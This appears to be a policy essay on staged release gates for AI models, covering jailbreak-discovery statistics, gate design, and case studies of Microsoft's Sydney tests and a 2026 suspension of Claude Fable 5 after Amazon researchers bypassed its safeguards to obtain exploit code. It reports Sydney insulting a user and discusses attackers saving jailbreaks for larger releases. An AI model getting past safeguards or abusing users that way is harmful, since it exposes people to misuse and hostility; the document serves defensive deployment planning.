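Suppose a developer has 200 reports of successful attacks after a week, and 60 kinds of attack have appeared only once. The chance that the next report will describe a new kind is about 30 per cent. If the developer has 1,000 reports a month later and 40 kinds have appeared only once, the chance has fallen to about 4 per cent. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts.

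In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply this estimate to beta tests of software. They describe it as an upper limit because some kinds of defect that have appeared only once aren't rare and just haven't appeared again yet. But it is an upper limit only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53 per cent of the time. With 100 reports, this rose to 89 per cent. They tested it only on simulated data, so a developer shouldn't treat a single low figure as a guarantee.

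The estimate requires a record of every report, including duplicates. If a developer keeps one entry for each jailbreak and deletes the rest, every jailbreak will look as if it was reported only once. Reports from automated red-teaming need a separate count because they reflect the attacks the software tends to generate rather than what people would do. The developer should also start a new count after each major change to the safeguards, since attackers look for other jailbreaks once one is fixed.

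A low figure can also be misleading if skilled attackers keep their methods secret. The figure doesn't measure severity, so a 4 per cent chance that the next report is new may be acceptable for swear words but not for working attack code.

A developer can also plot how quickly testers succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) defines a discovery curve as the chance that testers find a jailbreak within a given number of strategies. Suppose testers eventually break each of two models on 60 per cent of harmful tasks, but usually need two strategies for one model and fifteen for the other. The second model is much harder to attack, despite the equal success rates. The paper summarises this difference by the area under the curve, which is larger when testers find jailbreaks sooner.

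### Setting a stage's size and length

To choose the size of a stage, a developer can start from the number of failures it would tolerate after general release and work backwards:

*conversations needed = 3 ÷ (tolerated failure rate × share of failures that monitoring notices)*

With 500 million conversations a day after release, the results would be:

| Failures tolerated a day | Tolerated rate | Conversations needed if monitoring notices every failure | Conversations needed if it notices a fifth | Length at 200,000 conversations a day, noticing a fifth |
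|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 7.5 days |
| 500 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 million | 75 days |
| 50 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 150 million | About 2 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1.5 billion | About 20 years |

A stage of a few weeks can therefore show that a fairly common type of failure happens no more often than the developer would tolerate, but no practical stage can show this for a failure the developer would tolerate only five times a day. Better monitoring helps more than adding users. If the developer notices three-fifths of failures instead of one-fifth, it needs a third as many conversations and exposes fewer people to harm.

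The test also does harm. If the true rate is exactly at the tolerated limit and the developer notices a fifth of failures through monitoring, the stage will produce an average of 15 failures in every row of the table, of which the developer will notice three. For the most serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, the developer has to rely instead on red-teaming and methods like importance sampling.

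A rule that allows no failures will also reject many acceptable models. A model whose true rate is half the tolerated limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing a stage of this size without a noticed failure. To allow one noticed failure, the developer can replace the 3 in the formula with 4.7, which makes the stage more than 50 per cent larger. It must decide how many failures to allow before the stage starts, because otherwise it will be tempted to allow as many as it found.

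A stage should last several weeks even if it reaches the required number of conversations sooner. At 500 million conversations a day, a developer that opened the model to everyone could collect 2.8 million in about eight minutes, but that would leave no time for the developer to react or for attackers to learn. Behaviour also changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's release than between one model and the next, though changes OpenAI made along the way may partly explain this.

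The same formula applies to attackers if their effort is measured in days. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak that takes an average of 2,000 days of effort to find, the developer needs about 6,000 days of effort, or roughly 430 skilled attackers working for two weeks. The developer could hire some of them to reach that number.

Showing that the safeguards will last is much harder. If the developer wants 5,000 attackers to need a month on average to break them, the safeguards must allow no more than one jailbreak on average per 150,000 days of attacker effort. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need 450,000 days of effort without a jailbreak, which would take fifty attackers about 25 years. The developer should therefore expect a jailbreak soon after general release, and use part of the limited release to practise repairing one quickly.

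## Deciding to widen, hold or withdraw access

At the end of a stage, a developer can widen access, hold it or withdraw the model. The decision is easy if nothing went wrong or if there was a disaster. Most stages will end somewhere in between, for example with a jailbreak that engineers have fixed, a few hundred complaints and a launch date that the company has already announced. The developer has to set rules for these cases in advance.

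### What a workable gate contains

A gate needs a list of measures, with limits that determine the decision. For a chatbot on test in two countries, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Measure | Widen if | Hold if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | Repairs to all known ones have survived a week of new attacks | One still works, or its repair is less than a week old | People are using one for serious harm and staff can't block it within a day |
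| Honest requests that the safeguards block | Under 1% | 1% or more | – |
| Reports that a fluent speaker reads within 24 hours, in each test language | At least 95% | Under 95% | Nobody has read reports in one of the languages for three days |
| Chance that the next report describes a new kind of attack | Under 5% | 5% or more | – |

The developer widens access only if all four measures allow it, but one entry in the last column is enough to withdraw it, if necessary in just one country. Combining the measures into a total score would be worse, because a very low rate of wrong blocks could then offset a working jailbreak. If a number is missing, the developer should hold, because otherwise a week in which monitoring was broken would look like a week without attacks.

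A developer may discover during the stage that it set a limit badly. It can change the limit, but it should record who changed it and why, then restart the observation period. Without these requirements, the team will tend to loosen each limit just enough to fit the result it got.

The minimum observation period has to allow for late complaints as well as rare failures. A shop that pays a fake invoice may not notice until the real supplier asks for its money a month later. If victims typically take three weeks to complain, a two-week stage will end before most complaints arrive.

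The gate should also have a named person who can stop the expansion alone at any hour, and a deputy who can do so when that person is asleep. Neither the named person nor the deputy should earn a bonus if the launch happens on time. Widening access should need at least two people, because an unnecessary stop delays the rollout by a few days, while the harm from widening too early may be permanent.

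Microsoft and OpenAI gave a similar job to a committee, their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review by the board before a model's first release. The board's reviews included one of GPT-4. Staff documented for the board how they had measured and reduced the risks, and Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. A committee like this has more knowledge to draw on than any one person, but it can stop a release only if someone tells it about the release.

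People in the test countries need a way to report problems in their own language. Companies often give a test a code name and tell few people about it, but whoever receives the reports has to know that the test exists. The developer can check the reporting process by sending an invented report in each language every week and timing how long it takes to reach the person who can stop the expansion.

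Finally, the developer should rehearse a withdrawal by switching the model off in one country on a night when usage is low. This will show how long the shutdown takes, whether an older model takes over, and what happens to an agent halfway through booking a flight. Business customers should take part because their software may crash when the model is unavailable.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its executives agreed on a "fallback plan" because time for testing was tight, according to a company representative quoted by the Sun Journal. If the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the safety team had already tested. The team also held practice runs, with human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A fallback makes it easier to hold back a new version, because the company can still launch something.

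### What cloud software releases can teach

Cloud companies have used gates of this kind for years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google group their data centres into regions. Their engineers typically install a new version of a cloud service's software on a few machines first, then in one region, and then in larger and larger groups of regions. Automatic alarms compare error rates and response times with those of the old version. If either passes its limit, the system stops the release and restores the old version, often before an engineer responds.

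Engineers call the wait between release steps "bake time". Some faults appear only after a wait, such as a program that slowly uses up memory and fails after four days, or a calculation that goes wrong only when companies run month-end payroll. AI developers can copy the small first step, the fixed wait, the automatic alarms and the tested way of restoring the old version.

The precedent is weaker for misuse because most software faults appear without an adversary. A memory fault is about as likely to show up in the first region as in the fortieth if both have similar machines and traffic. But an attacker who finds a jailbreak in the first country can save it for a larger release.

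Suppose a fraudster in the test country could earn €5,000 by using a jailbreak now and another €100,000 by using it after the model's global release. If he uses it now, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and fixing it before that release. If he waits, the chance is only 20 per cent, because somebody else would have to find it.

*using it now: €5,000 + 0.5 × €100,000 = €55,000*

*waiting: 0.8 × €100,000 = €80,000*

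If the next step in a release is large, an attacker who has found a jailbreak can do better by waiting for it, and the developer won't see the jailbreak used during the test. But suppose the next step is small and worth only €10,000 to the attacker. In this invented example, which ignores all later steps, using the jailbreak now brings €10,000 and waiting brings €8,000. This suggests that a developer should avoid jumping from one country to the whole world. Cloud engineers can enlarge their steps quickly once the early ones go well, but an AI developer that does so gives attackers a reason to wait. Paying people to report jailbreaks also helps, although a reward is more likely to persuade a hobbyist than a fraudster who expects to earn more by using one.

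Withdrawing an AI model works less well than rolling back a cloud service. Restoring the old version of a cloud service usually ends the problem. Withdrawing a model stops it from giving new answers, but attackers keep the code, images or instructions they already have. Misuse also rarely sets off an alarm within seconds, so people have to notice and report it.

### Microsoft's tests in India

Microsoft's tests in India of a chatbot code-named Sydney show how a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted several of the chatbot's replies on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

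Mollman notes that *Fortune* could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic. But a second person in the same thread complained of dubious answers, and claimed to have used the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes one of these answers, in which the chatbot told the user, "You are human, and I am bot." Gupta had also reported that the chatbot got facts wrong and dismissed a real tweet by Elon Musk as a fake.

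The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum didn't seem to know what the complaint was about. She asked whether it concerned "a Bing issue", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*.

Microsoft announced its new Bing, with a built-in chatbot, in early February 2023, more than two months after Gupta's post. It first opened the service to a limited group, mostly from a waiting list. Within days, users were describing similar behaviour. In a conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and claimed he was unhappily married. Microsoft said very long conversations were confusing the underlying model, and it limited their length. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the limit was then five turns.

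Outsiders noticed the old forum thread only after that. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, found it and concluded that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before the US. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed part of this, saying that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", that the company had begun testing it in India in late 2020, and that what it learned there had helped with the new Bing. Microsoft did not comment when *Fortune* asked about Gupta's exchange.

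### The reports about GPT-4

Microsoft's statement refers to "earlier models", which leaves open the more serious question of whether the company also tested GPT-4 in India before its public release and without the joint safety board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays an early report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model there and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not shared this. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations.

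The claim got far more attention in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised it on 6 April, and *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its passage on India. According to that passage, Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" there without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

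That passage does not name GPT-4, but thezvi and the Indian news outlet Madhyamam both take it to mean an early version of that model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that users in India weren't told which model they were using.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, and Madhyamam dates this confirmation to after the *New Yorker* article. The confirmation does not by itself establish that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. The evidence for that is still the accounts of people at OpenAI.

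It is also unclear which model produced the replies that Gupta posted. If it was an older one, Microsoft could reasonably have expected GPT-4 to behave better, and Gupta's complaint was only a weak warning about the new Bing. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft already had a complaint about much the same system that it opened to the public in February.

### Whether the test or the company failed

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. According to Semafor, he later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints. The test did detect the problem, in that a member of the public encountered it, described it accurately and told the company, but the complaint did not get from the forum to the people preparing the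 launch.

The Decoder goes further and concludes that Microsoft knew about the flaws and launched anyway. The forum thread is too little evidence for that, since it shows only that one customer support employee read a complaint and didn't understand it. Parakhin's explanation is believable but a weak defence, because a company that tests a chatbot on the public for two years ought to search its own forum for the chatbot's name.

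A limit on the rate of complaints might not have stopped the launch, because Microsoft had an unknown number of users in India and only a couple of reports are public. A better rule would send every report of a threat or insult from the chatbot to a safety team, however rare. Engineers could then have replayed Gupta's conversation on the new model and continued it for fifty more turns. They might well have found in December that long conversations were a problem, and could have launched Bing with the limit on turns already in place.

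Microsoft executives defended the public launch as a way to learn. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, made the same general argument that month, according to *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre would rather companies kept their products in the lab until they had fully tested them.

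Scott may be right about laboratories, but a user in India had found the behaviour without a laboratory or a worldwide launch. Microsoft also did much of what a careful developer should. The company says it red-teamed Bing in several rounds before the preview and released it in steps so that it could deal with new problems before more people had access. The February preview worked as a stage, since Microsoft found the fault and restricted the chatbot while access was still limited, but users had already shown the company the same kind of fault once before.

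### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a model was completely withdrawn three days after its launch. Anthropic had released it on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. Its staff and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking them, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attacks.

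Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a way around some of the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees.

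According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government cited national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one. Anthropic is therefore the main source for both the government's concern and the company's reply.

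Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that Anthropic had refused earlier that year to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Without an explanation, the order was bound to raise suspicion of a political motive, though the refusal doesn't prove there was one.

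An order that restricts access by nationality is almost impossible to follow precisely. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including that of Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Its older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. Such controls would make a future withdrawal narrower, but they would require asking millions of people for their passports.

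Access came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic agreed that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard, but denied that this was dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic tried eight other models on the single demonstration of an exploit, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same result.

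Anthropic says it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a jailbreak can get a forbidden answer that isn't dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classed the Amazon finding as minor because it involved routine defensive work that the classifiers would have blocked out of caution.

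The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this output gave attackers nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about the technique, because an attacker could use the same prompt on much harder code. Anthropic could have tested the bypass on tasks that weaker models fail, as OpenAI did with its best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set a Mythos-class model apart, but its account includes no such test. For the first few days officials had even less evidence, so there was a case for caution while someone checked. If the results with the weaker models were available early on, there was a much weaker case for keeping the model from everyone for almost three weeks.

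Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, almost no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. That is hard to dispute given how often expert testers find jailbreaks. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

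During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and people will look for others. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

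The repair also made the product worse for honest users. The new classifier raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. Even an increase of half a percentage point would interrupt another 50,000 of every 10 million honest requests. This is odd, because by Anthropic's own account the classifier now blocks routine defensive work that many weaker models will do for anyone. Accepting these false alarms may have been necessary to get the model back.

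### Speed, authority and evidence

| | Sydney | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning | A user's post on a support forum | A report by Amazon researchers |
| Time until access changed | About three months after the post | Three days after the launch |
| Who decided | Microsoft | The US government |
| What changed | Shorter conversations | No access for anyone |
| Evidence at the time | A few users' accounts | A demonstration on a few minor flaws |

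The Amazon researchers' report led to action within days because it reached people with the power to act. Gupta's complaint was public and just as easy to understand, but it took almost three months to reach anyone with that power. A user in a test country has a harder time reaching those people than a large company that already works with the developer, so the developer has to make sure complaints get to them regardless of who is complaining.

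Microsoft had every technical detail it needed and could have acted sooner on its own authority. The US government had the authority to act against a company that disagreed, which is valuable when a developer ignores a real danger. But it gave no reasons in its letter, so Anthropic had to work out what the concern was before it could answer it properly. An order suspending access should at least identify the behaviour, the evidence and the result that would end the suspension. A developer that decides to withdraw its own model should identify the same things, so that its engineers know what to fix.

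Both responses were also out of proportion to the problem. Microsoft did nothing about a fault that it could have reduced by limiting the number of turns in a conversation. The government's order withdrew a model from all users because of a technique that Anthropic could have blocked while pausing new sign-ups or disabling some security functions. A developer can prepare such partial measures in advance and reserve full withdrawal for harm that is severe, spreading and impossible to block in time.

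After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its proposal scores each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The first criterion should limit the overall score. The Amazon technique seems to have been easy to use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. If companies just added up the points, a simple and widely known trick could look serious even if it didn't help attackers. The criteria also only suit attacks. They would give no useful score to Sydney's insults, which came up in conversation with an ordinary user, so a gate needs other measures for such failures.

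For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that people are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has launched a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks. It also offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards. If Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 during an early-access stage, they might have reported the same bypass while the model had only a few hundred users, and suspending it then would have disrupted very little.

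### How competition weakens gates

When a company holds access, it can see the customers it loses and the investors it worries, but not the harm it prevents. A rival's launch makes those losses larger and more urgent. When Microsoft released the new Bing, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because of inaccurate and unpredictable answers. Microsoft went ahead. The companies had a joint safety board, but Microsoft owned the product and OpenAI could only advise.

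Competition also shortens the time for finding problems. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI gave evaluators days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Faster tools could explain part of the change, but they can't shorten the month it takes a victim to notice a fake invoice. So a company under pressure is likely to cut the minimum observation period before any other part of a gate.

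A company can also bypass a safety review by deciding that it doesn't apply. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. David Schizer, a paid expert witness for Musk, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his testimony doesn't establish what happened. His point is still right, because a company that skips a review and gets lucky will find it easier to skip the next one.

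A similar thing happened at Microsoft in 2024, when researchers in Beijing published the model WizardLM-2 without the safety board's required check. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* describes how the company then removed it, but people may already have downloaded copies. A technical lock that prevents publication until the board has signed would be more reliable than a policy that busy people have to remember.

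Rivals' models also affect the standard a model must meet before access is widened. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did is a fair way to judge how much harm a release adds. But if every developer compares its model with whatever is already available, one careless release lowers the standard for everybody else, because each later developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. To limit this, a developer can compare its model with a fixed set of older models, named before the stage begins, and keep an absolute limit for the worst harms regardless of what rivals have released.

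Competitors can also strengthen gates, because they are good at finding one another's faults and have a reason to report them. Amazon, which develops its own models, found a fault in Fable 5 that remained after thousands of hours of red-teaming. A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would make it harder for a company to exaggerate a rival's faults or play down its own.

No developer alone can remove the pressure to widen access early, but it can make giving in harder. Before a stage starts, it can publish the conditions for widening access, including the limits, the minimum period and the name of the person who can stop the expansion, and leave out only details that would help attackers. If it then widens access early, customers, journalists and regulators will know which limit it ignored. A government that wants all developers to hold access under the same conditions would have to write those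 conditions into law, since a company that holds voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't.
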